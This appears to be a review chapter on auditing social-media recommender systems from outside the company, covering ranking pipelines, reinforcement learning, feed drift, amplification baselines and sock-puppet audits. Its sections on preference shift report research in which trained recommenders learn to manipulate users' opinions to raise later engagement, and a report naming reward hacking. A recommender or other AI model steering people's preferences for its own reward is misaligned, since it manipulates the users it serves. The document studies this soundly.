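# Auditing deployed recommender systems from outside the company

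## How learned recommenders work and what an outsider can see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. They fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, and learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, sharing or coming back. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) puts TikTok's audience at more than a billion users, who spend an average of nearly an hour a day in the app.

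Companies publish little about how their recommender systems choose what to show. Researchers, journalists and regulators audit these systems from outside to learn what a feed shows, to whom, and whether it changes the people who use it. Some auditors run fake accounts, some collect records from real users, and a few have obtained data or experiments from the companies. The conclusions these methods can support depend on what happens when someone opens a feed.

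### One request to a video feed

When a user opens the app, it sends a request to the company's servers, which have a fraction of a second to answer. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the Chinese short-video company handles more than 400,000 requests a second and allows less than 500 milliseconds for each. The servers first look up what the user recently watched or liked, whom they follow, and perhaps their age or IP address.

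The recommender then has to narrow down the catalogue. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube catalogue on the order of a hundred million videos. No large model can score all of those for every visit, so a fast, rough model called a candidate generator picks out a few hundred that suit the user. X's documentation for the code of its For You feed (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. One fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches all other posts. A neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another network does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked.

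A larger model now predicts how the user would react to each remaining candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions. Most are welcome to the company, such as a like, a reply, a share or a video view. Four are not: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

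$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The company chooses these weights, and they strongly affect the ranking. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, the second post scores higher, 0.34 to 0.20, even though the predictions are the same.

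Ranking is mostly sorting by score, with some adjustments. X, for example, lowers the score of repeated posts by the same author, runs a last check for spam and violent material, and mixes in advertisements. The app displays the result, and the server logs which items appeared and what the user did with each.

Those logs are the training data for the next version of the model, and the delay can be short. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes YouTube experiments in which new events reached the model in under 24 hours. The recommender is therefore trained on behavior it has influenced, and every method in this field has to deal with that loop.

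### Reinforcement learning and the later visit

The system described so far predicts the user's immediate reaction and ranks by it. Ie and colleagues call this "myopic", and in 2019 they considered it the normal way to build a recommender. Reinforcement learning sets a different problem. It has four parts, which Chen and colleagues define for YouTube roughly as follows:

- The *state* $s_t$ is a description of the user at step $t$, built from their history with the system.
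- The *action* $a_t$ is the item to recommend.
- The *reward* $r_t$ is a number computed from what the user does next, such as minutes watched. A video that YouTube recommended and the user did not click earned zero.
- The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learned rule that gives the probability of recommending each item in each state.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

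$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the problem reduces to the myopic one. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses an objective of the same form, so the formulation is still current.

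Suppose a user would watch for 5 minutes now and 2 minutes on each of the next two visits if shown video A, but 4 minutes now and 5 minutes on each of those visits if shown video B. A system that predicts immediate watch time shows A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted watch time is $5 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 8.42$ minutes for A and $4 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 12.55$ minutes for B, so a reinforcement learner shows B.

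B would lead to more watching later because it has changed the user, who is part of the state. Perhaps it introduced them to a sport they now follow, or made them anxious about something they now keep checking. The sum is the same in both cases. This is why people worry that such systems might learn to shift what users want, though the objective alone does not show that any deployed system has done so. The same objective can also work in the user's favour. In a simulation by Ie and colleagues, the policies trained for long-term value recommended documents of much higher quality than the myopic policy did, but the researchers had designed the simulator so that better documents lengthened sessions.

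Designers of real systems choose how far into the future to count rewards. Chen and colleagues added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. That period can capture whether someone watches another video this evening, but it is far too short to capture a change in their politics over a year.

Companies also cannot test a half-trained policy on millions of people, so they train on logs from older systems, which over-represent the items those systems tended to show. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that favours the worst ones. By their formula, training on its logs without correction gives the best item under 5% of recommendations, the same share as the worst. They correct for this by weighting each logged example by $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing that item and $\beta$ is the estimated probability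 that the older systems would have chosen it.

On YouTube, this correction nearly tripled the share of the model's suggestions that came from outside the most-suggested videos. Watch time did not change significantly, so an engineer tracking only watch time would have missed the shift in suggestions.

### Which deployed systems use it

YouTube is the best-documented older case. Chen and colleagues describe a recommender that ran in production there, and one refinement, which accounted for the page showing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85%. But this recommender was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the videos they proposed. Ie and colleagues changed the ranker itself, using a method called SlateQ. For a small fraction of users over three weeks, the ranker used an estimate of long-term engagement in place of its estimate of immediate engagement,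 and engagement rose significantly compared with the production system. The paper documents a live test but not a permanent launch, and neither paper shows what YouTube runs in 2026.

The clearest recent reports come from Kuaishou. Its OneRec system replaces the separate stages with a single model that generates a code for the next video, much as a language model generates the next word. In June 2025 it handled about 25% of requests in the main feeds of Kuaishou's two apps. Its training includes reinforcement learning. The model proposes 512 videos for each user in a sample, and a second network, trained on clicks, likes, watch time and other signals, gives each video a "preference score". Training then makes the model more likely to generate the videos that scored above the average for their group of 512, and less likely to generate the rest.

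OneRec's preference score rates one video for one user and does not count what that user will do on later visits. In the formula above, this part of OneRec is therefore much closer to $\gamma = 0$ than YouTube's system was. Longer-term behavior may still influence the system, because Kuaishou's engineers also judge it by time spent in the app and by a seven-day measure of user activity.

Two later Kuaishou papers show the approach spreading. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists "potential reward hacking" among the limits of relying on a reward model alone, because the policy can find items that the reward model rates highly for reasons that have little to do with what users like. OneRec-V2 raised time spent by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in the Lite app. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender, serving over 400 million daily users, in which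 the ranking model supplies the reward for training the retrieval model.

X has published more of its ranking code than any other large social network. Its first release of 2026 came on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation, which X updated in May, describes a model that predicts engagement. It does not mention reinforcement learning. Because the documentation mostly covers ranking, it is decent evidence about how X ranks posts but weaker evidence about how X trains the model.

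For most feeds that outsiders audit, including TikTok's, nobody outside the company knows how much it uses reinforcement learning. Masood and colleagues describe the short-video apps' algorithms only as proprietary.

A feed can change in lasting ways without any reinforcement learning, so this gap in knowledge is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform that was trying to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Its use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

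Luo and colleagues think the old feed had been showing some users too little celebrity content. In their account, the campaign exposed those users to it, their responses went into the logs, and the updated recommender served more of it. The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute. The explanation is less certain because it depends on interpreting the platform's logs, but it requires only a system that updates on its users' behaviour. An auditor can therefore detect drift by testing the feed, whether the cause is a long-horizon reward or a click predictor that the company retrains every night.

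### The ladder of access

The quality of an outsider's test depends on what they can access. The table lists levels of access, starting with what anyone has and ending with what a company almost never grants.

| Access | What the researcher works with | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Visible output | The feed as an account receives it | Simulated accounts |
| A user's own records | Viewing history, likes, sometimes the feed itself | Data donation |
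| Public data interfaces | Public posts and their view or like counts | Bulk collection and statistical comparison |
| Non-public data on request | Company records, such as who saw what | Analysis by approved researchers |
| Company experiments | Outcomes for users who randomly got different feeds | Comparison with a control or holdout group |
| Code and weights | The ranking program and the trained model | Code review, and running the model on chosen inputs |

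A simulated account, or sock puppet, is run by a researcher's program that imitates a user and records what the platform shows the account. The researcher controls everything the account does, which makes causes easier to isolate, but the behaviour is not a real user's. Data donation, in which users hand over their own records, captures real behaviour, but the researcher controls none of it, so causes are harder to isolate.

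Masood and colleagues combined donated TikTok histories covering 2.65 million videos with browsing sessions by 68 users. They found that recommendations did not reflect the actions a user had just performed, although many TikTok users believe that a like or a skip immediately changes their feed. TikTok may prepare videos in batches, update its profile of the user slowly, or deliberately give little weight to single actions. The study could not determine the cause because all three would look the same to a user.

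A program can request public posts in bulk through a public data interface, but a post's view count does not identify the users the recommender chose to show it to. The company keeps those records internally, and in the EU the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request some of them.

A company can run experiments to answer questions that outsiders can't answer from any of these records, because it can assign feeds to users at random. It may also withhold a change from some users, called a holdout group, to measure the change's effect. Luo and colleagues could compare treated and untreated users during the campaign and for weeks afterwards, with detailed logs of what each group saw. Someone with a few dozen sock puppets could not have detected a 2.18% change in total use by real people.

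Code and weights are the highest level of access, but they do not replace the lower levels. After Twitter (now X) published its engagement formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that a post's score affects its reach through a feedback loop with users. Only the company could know the size of that effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

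Published code can also be incomplete. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called X's earlier 2026 release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August 2026, X addressed part of that complaint with a much larger release that includes the weights on different signals. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch article in which an X executive said outsiders can run the ranker themselves.

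The published code may not be the code that X runs. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check whether they match, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, a researcher can run the published ranker and compare its output with the feed a test account receives. Any mismatch would be hard to interpret because the researcher lacks the live pool of posts and the user data that X's deployed ranker uses.

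## How drift and amplification are defined and measured

Suppose someone's TikTok feed becomes mostly political over a month. The recommender may have detected an interest they already had, the videos may have given them a new one, or an election may be coming and everyone's feed looks like that. Telling these cases apart takes three separate measurements. *Feed drift* is change over time in the mix of content an account receives. *Preference shift* is change in what the person wants, believes or follows. *Amplification* is how much more exposure some content gets under the recommender than under a stated baseline, such as a feed in order of posting.

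Feed drift, changes in a user's views, and amplification can each occur without the others. A feed can drift toward cycling because the recommender has detected that the user already cycles. A user can come to distrust vaccines while the share of vaccine videos in their feed stays flat. And a feed can hold steady at 30% politics for a year while carrying twice as much politics as a chronological feed would.

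### Feed drift

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, define drift as a gradual change over time in the proportion of videos of a given kind in a user's feed. Write $p_t$ for that proportion at step $t$, where a step might be a day or a batch of videos. The total change is $p_T - p_0$. The slope $b$ comes from fitting a line to all the steps:

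$$p_t = a + b\,t + \text{error}$$

An account whose share of political videos rises evenly from 20% to 50% over 15 days has a slope of 2 percentage points a day. An account that jumps from 20% to 50% on the second day and stays there has changed just as much, but its fitted slope is far lower, so the curve is worth plotting too.

Neither number separates the recommender's response to the account from whatever was happening on the platform that month. For that, auditors run a control account without the interest in question and subtract its change, a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

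$$\text{drift} = (p_T - p_0)_{\text{seeded}} - (p_T - p_0)_{\text{control}}$$

A seeded account is one to which the researcher has given a history that signals an interest, here in politics. If the share of political videos rises from 20% to 50% for the seeded account and from 10% to 12% for the control, the drift is $30 - 2 = 28$ percentage points.

The subtraction assumes that both accounts would have followed the same trend if the researcher had not seeded one of them. Election news could easily violate that assumption. If it added 2 points to an ordinary feed and 10 to the feed of someone who already watches politics, 8 of the 28 points would reflect the news. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain one of the shifts they saw in political videos. They also ran accounts interested in cooking to see how TikTok treats a popular but uncontroversial topic.

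Depending on the denominator, an auditor could also accurately report the same change in a feed as a rise or a fall. Pecher and colleagues track the share of the feed that matches the user's interests, the share of those matching videos that are on a polarising topic, and the share of the polarising videos that take each side. Suppose a feed of 100 videos starts with 10 on vaccines and 10 on cooking, for a user interested in both, and ends with 30 on vaccines and 50 on cooking. Vaccine videos have risen from 10% to 30% of the whole feed, but fallen from 50% to 37.5% of the videos that match the user's interests.

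An audit also has to label the videos. Pecher and colleagues encountered more than 80,000, too many to label by hand, so they used the language model GPT-4.1. On a hand-labelled test set, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time. Errors of this size mostly shrink the estimate of drift. If the labeller catches a fraction $s$ of the target videos and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the measured share is $f + (s-f)\,p_t$, so every difference in share is multiplied by $s-f$. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a true drift of 28 points would be measured as about 25. But if the labeller's error rates change during the audit, for instance because a new slang term appears, the audit can measure drift where there is none.

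### Amplification and the choice of baseline

Amplification is a ratio:

$$A = \frac{\text{exposure under the recommender}}{\text{exposure under the baseline}}$$

The cleanest known measurement of amplification comes from inside a company. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared that group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. For a given set of tweets, they calculated the share of each group that encountered at least one, then divided the ranked-feed share by the chronological share. They report the result as a percentage above or below equality, so 0% means equal reach and 50% means that someone with the ranked feed was 50% more likely to see at least one of the tweets.

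Even with a random control group, measured amplification depends on which accounts are counted together. Imagine two parties with two politicians each, and 100 users on each kind of feed. Each politician reaches 10 users in the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked feed, an amplification of 100%. Party A's politicians reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed but 40 different people in the ranked one, so the party's combined reach quadruples. Party B's politicians reach 20 different people in the chronological feed and the same 20 people as each other in the ranked one, so the party's combined reach does not change. Huszár and colleagues similarly found differences between parties that disappeared when they measured politicians individually.

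The ranking algorithm also affected the control group indirectly, because people with chronological feeds still saw what people with ranked feeds chose to share. This probably made the two groups look more alike and the measured amplification smaller than the actual amplification.

Most auditors have no such group and must choose a baseline, and the choice can reverse the finding. Suppose political posts fill 30% of a user's ranked feed, 20% of their chronological feed and 40% of their own clicks. Amplification is $30/20 = 1.5$ relative to the chronological feed, so the recommender has increased the user's exposure to politics. It is $30/40 = 0.75$ relative to the clicks, so the recommender shows this user less politics than they choose for themselves.

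| Baseline | A ratio above 1 means the recommender shows more of the content than... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | the accounts the user follows would supply in order of posting | The recommender has influenced whom the user follows |
| Available supply | a random draw from the catalogue would contain | Outsiders rarely know the catalogue, and most of it interests almost nobody |
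| Stated preference | the user says they want | It takes a survey, and people can rate only what they have seen |
| User's own choices | the user would pick unaided | Earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices |
| Accounts with other interests | the recommender shows to a different kind of user | Anything the recommender does to both kinds cancels out |

The chronological feed is the most common baseline on Twitter and X, partly because users can switch to it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 people, capturing both feeds at the same moment, and explained what the comparison cannot settle. If the ranked feed contains angrier posts, the algorithm may be exploiting users' reflexive reactions, or users may prefer the angrier posts from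 the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. The ranked feed also affects the chronological baseline, because users tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and people who post may learn to write what it ranks highly.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data by account. They call their comparison a description of what users experienced rather than a strict causal estimate of what the algorithm does beyond users' preferences. That seems the right way to read most chronological comparisons.

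To measure preferences directly, Milli and colleagues showed each participant about twenty tweets, asked whether they wanted to see more like each one, and built a third feed from the ten that scored highest. The ranked feed was angrier and more partisan than both this feed and the chronological one, which makes it harder to argue that the algorithm was only showing people what they wanted on reflection. However, hostility toward the reader's political opponents was about as common in the third feed as in the ranked one. The evidence is limited because the pool of tweets was small and the ranking algorithm had already picked half of them.

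*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* takes a different route, needed because its feeds belong to simulated accounts that have no wishes to survey. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares how often an author $u$ appears in the feeds of left-leaning accounts with how often the same author appears for politically balanced accounts:

$$a_u = \left(\frac{\bar{E}^{\text{left}}_u + 1}{\bar{E}^{\text{balanced}}_u + 1} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

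Here $\bar{E}$ is the author's average weighted number of appearances per 1,000 tweets, and adding 1 keeps the formula defined for authors whom the balanced accounts never see. The value $a_u$ measures how differently X treats left-leaning accounts, so it would be zero if X promoted a politician equally to everyone.

The strongest case for using people's own choices comes from Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Their puzzle was that simulated accounts on YouTube kept finding recommendations that led toward extreme videos, while browsing records from real people suggested that recommendations were not the main way people reached them. They built a small model with 600 users, 600 items in five political categories, and a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. Each user $i$ gets some utility $m_{ij}$ from each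 item $j$. The baseline for a topic $q$ is the share of it the user would consume if they picked from the whole catalogue $C$ in proportion to utility:

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}$$

In one run, users clicked at random, as a crude simulated account would. For those who started from a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the recommender amplified them by a factor of almost 1.4 relative to supply. In the other run, users chose according to utility and on average consumed less extreme content than $r_{iq}$, so by this measure the same recommender reduced consumption of extreme content.

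Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer the model as a possible explanation and do not claim that it reproduces YouTube. It does show that an audit with indiscriminate clicking can't determine what happens to real viewers. But the users in the model have fixed tastes. If a feed changes what people want, their choices change too, and an audit that uses those choices as its baseline will find no amplification in the cases where the recommender has had the most influence.

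The right baseline depends on the purpose. A user deciding whether to turn ranking off needs a comparison with the chronological feed, because that is what they would get instead. Someone who suspects that ranking exploits users' impulses needs a comparison with what users say they want.

### Preference shift and the incentive to cause it

Measuring preference shift also requires a baseline, because people's preferences change even without a recommender. The shift caused by the recommender is the difference between what a person wants after using it and what the same person would have wanted otherwise. Nobody can observe what the person would have wanted, and what they do want can be inferred only from behaviour or surveys.

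There is reason to expect such a shift because, under the objective described earlier, a reinforcement learner gains from any change in the user that leads to more watching later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general point that a system that predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls the latter *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender could do this by changing what a given user likes or by changing which users stay. For example, a feed that drives moderates off the platform ends up with a more predictable audience even if no individual has changed.

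Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner acts on. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A recommender scored only on immediate clicks should leave the incentive hidden, since later clicks don't raise its score.

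They tested this with a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training the learners almost never did. Many did cooperate once they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when the replacements were made, so selection favoured a long-term strategy even though the learners' own objective counted only immediate reward. Learners using a different algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any selection.

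This matters for real recommenders because companies select too. Kuaishou's engineers, for instance, train largely on immediate reactions but judge the results partly by a seven-day measure of activity. Whether that selection is strong enough to matter is unknown, and Krueger and colleagues did not test anything like it. In their simulated news recommender, population-based training produced faster and larger changes in both users' interests and the mix of users. Some shift was guaranteed because they had written the rule that seeing an article raises interest in its topic, so the experiment concerns how much the training method adds.

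Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that change a user's opinions to increase engagement. They draw the recommender's problem as a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. Tampering is *learnable* if that path exists and changing the opinions increases reward. A system *exploits* tampering if its trained policy, $\pi$, makes different recommendations in at least one situation from $\pi'$, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect what users want.

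The definition is precise but nearly unusable for an auditor, who would have to retrain the system on people it cannot influence. This is easier in a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender to make 30 recommendations per user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each simulated user started with a set probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards.

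The recommender learned to exploit this effect. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics and much of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles, which they mostly ignored. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked more. It used the reverse strategy with right-wing users and did not tamper with the centrist user's preferences. Training kept converging on this tampering policy, even though a simple rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the best-performing source earned a similar reward.

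Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate the shift before a company deploys a policy. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as a list $x_t$, so that the product $x_t^\top u_t$ gives the item's value to the user. They then compare the preferences that develop under the policy $\pi$ with "safe" ones:

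$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The items are those the user picks under $\pi$. $D$ is large when people enjoy things they would not have enjoyed had their preferences developed safely. Carroll and colleagues define the safe preferences as either the user's initial preferences or those that would develop under a recommender that shows random items. They recognize that the random recommender only roughly approximates natural change, and they treat a high $D$ as a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

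In their simulation, a reinforcement learner produced 7.49 units of engagement and a myopic recommender produced 5.71. The same recommendations were worth −1.09 and 2.01 when valued by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. The difference, $D$, was 8.58 for the reinforcement learner and 3.70 for the myopic recommender, which also shifted users' preferences, but less. A reinforcement learner penalized for such shifts had a $D$ of 0.71 and still produced 5.28 units of engagement.

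Those figures use the simulation's true preferences. A company would have to estimate its users' preferences from its logs, and when Carroll and colleagues did so with a learned model of the users, the −1.09 became 2.05. The model still ranked the unpenalised learner below the penalised one, but it missed much of the shift.

All of these results come from formal models or from simulated users whose susceptibility the researchers set. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive, and that how much of this happens in practice "has yet to be measured". The papers make a good case that the incentive is real and that ordinary training methods can find it, but they don't estimate its size on any platform.

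*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of slower feedback loops, uses data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm to examine the claim that recommenders widen what each person consumes. Comparing heavy users of the recommender with light users can suggest that they do. Following users over time while holding their reliance constant shows that each person's consumption instead narrows under every recommender tested. An auditor who compares heavy and light users in a single snapshot could therefore get the direction of change wrong.

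### Performative power

A different approach is to set motives aside and measure how far a platform *could* move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this for a group of $n$ users and a list of actions $f$ that the platform could take, such as deploying another ranking model:

$$P = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\right)\right]$$

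Here $z_i$ is some current fact about user $i$ (such as minutes spent on a genre of video), $z_i^{f}$ is what it would be if the platform took action $f$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over users for each action and takes the action with the largest average.

Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a day, and a new ranking model would change that to 15, 10 and 35. Total viewing would stay at 60 minutes, so a company tracking only the total would see no change. Performative power is based on the average absolute change per person, which here is $(5 + 10 + 5)/3 \approx 6.7$ minutes.

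Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish between learning and steering. They prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain from steering, so a firm with little of it does nearly as well by fitting its model to people as they are. In their market model, a monopolist that can personalise has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with none.

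An outside auditor can use the formula without knowing the platform's code, its objective or whether it uses reinforcement learning. Because $P$ is the largest effect over all possible actions, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on $P$. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that an investigator can apply the formula to a platform's past conduct as well as to what it might do next.

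Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied it in a field experiment on search engines rather than feeds. The European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how much a result's position affects clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts a page of results and rearranges it at random, in about 40 milliseconds, before displaying it. For five months, 85 volunteers searched as usual with the extension running, and it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

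Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks from the combined effect of moving down one place and having ads and boxes above it. Relevance also affected clicks, because Google's first choice drew more clicks in the top spot than the second or third result did when the extension put them there.

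This randomised experiment, run from outside the company, is real evidence of steering. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the public, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the UK. A more serious limit is that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging one page does not alter how a person behaves on the next, so that they could analyse each search separately. They kept the changes small to make that assumption plausible. The experiment therefore measures influence over a single click and could not have detected a lasting change in what people want.

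## Audits with simulated accounts

A simulated account can watch nothing but gambling videos for a week, which the researchers could hardly have asked of the 85 volunteers they needed for the search-engine experiment. The method's main attraction is that a researcher can also run a second account that differs from the first in a single respect.

Audits with simulated accounts grew out of research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Other researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar audits for internet platforms and described five designs. Auditors can read the platform's code, ask users what they see, send the platform automated queries (a scraping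 audit), run simulated accounts (a sock puppet audit), or recruit people to act as testers (a crowdsourced audit). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later gave regulators a list of six methods, in which requests through a platform's official data interface are a separate method.

Sandvig and colleagues saw that sock puppets would let researchers study sensitive subjects, such as how a platform treats people with HIV, without questioning anyone. Although they expected US computer-crime law to rule out the method in many important cases and thought human testers were more promising, many auditors have used sock puppets.

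### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with new accounts that carry no traces of earlier tests. Before each TikTok test in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues reset the advertising identifier on every simulated phone, cleared the app's stored data, registered with random email addresses, and gave TikTok no interests or contacts. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next.

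The accounts also need a location and a device. Platforms can infer location from an IP address, so Pecher and colleagues sent their TikTok traffic through residential connections in the United States and set the language and time zone to match. The *Empire Amplifier* team ran its computers in Kyrgyzstan, which is harder to arrange but more reliable. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found that some of their proxy servers were not in the countries the provider had listed. They suspect this is why TikTok banned some of their accounts.

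Seeding then gives the recommender a first signal of the account's interests. Kaplan and colleagues seeded accounts by searching TikTok for a topic and watching the first 25 results. Only 1.5% of the videos in an unseeded feed were about sports betting, so an account that only scrolled would have had few chances to show interest in the topic.

After seeding, the program follows an interaction rule, which fixes what it does with each item. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts watched videos on their topic to the end and skipped everything else within two seconds. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), which audited YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign, used a much simpler rule. The program picked a news video at random, watched for about five minutes, and then, without clicking, liking or searching, let autoplay choose the next four. This method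 measures what YouTube plays by default, but not how it responds to a user's choices.

The auditor should record the feed without influencing it. TikTok's "Share" button reveals a video's web address, but pressing it might count as a sign of interest, so Kaplan and colleagues found the address in the app's network traffic instead. The auditor then labels the videos by topic or stance and compares the accounts.

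Accounts are comparable only if they run at the same time and from the same place. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, give the reasons. New videos keep changing what YouTube can recommend, servers in different regions may hold different catalogues, and companies test different versions of an algorithm on different users. They therefore ran all their accounts from one location and kept each pair within a few seconds of each other at every step. They also ran several accounts with identical settings, to measure how much feeds differ for no reason the auditor controls:

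$$\text{effect} = \bar d(A, B) - \bar d(A, A')$$

Here $\bar d(A,B)$ is the average difference between feeds collected under settings $A$ and $B$, and $\bar d(A,A')$ is the average difference between feeds collected under the same settings.

Feeds can differ widely even between accounts set up the same way. Mosnar and colleagues ran two TikTok accounts at the same time, with the same location and the same rule, and the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. An auditor who ran one account in Ohio in January and another in Berlin in March would see very different feeds regardless of what they were testing.

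### From hashtags to language models

Early programs matched keywords. In *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022), a "Lingerer" account watched a video twice if its description contained a chosen tag or keyword, and skipped the rest. A "Liker" watched the matching videos once and liked them, and a baseline account watched everything once. Such rules are easy to describe and repeat, but they only work for interests that creators label. Aarne notes that dance and comedy videos, which are common on TikTok, usually have no tag that identifies them.

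Some audits now use language models to help run the accounts. Kaplan and colleagues kept a fixed rule and used a model only to decide whether a video was on topic, while Pecher and colleagues used one to predict how the user would react. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), the model chose every action. The audit ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from Election Day in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, built from US census data and a survey-based typology of American political views. For every post, GPT-4o received the text and the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

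This let them separate who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. Older and younger people get different feeds partly because they click on different things. Morosini and colleagues kept the persona $p$, and so the behaviour, fixed and changed only what X could see, such as the birth date on the profile:

$$\text{effect}_p = \bar Y_p(\text{changed profile}) - \bar Y_p(\text{original profile})$$

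Here $\bar Y_p$ is the average of an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, over accounts with persona $p$. Of the 80 accounts with each persona, 20 kept the original profile and three groups of 20 showed a different age, gender or location.

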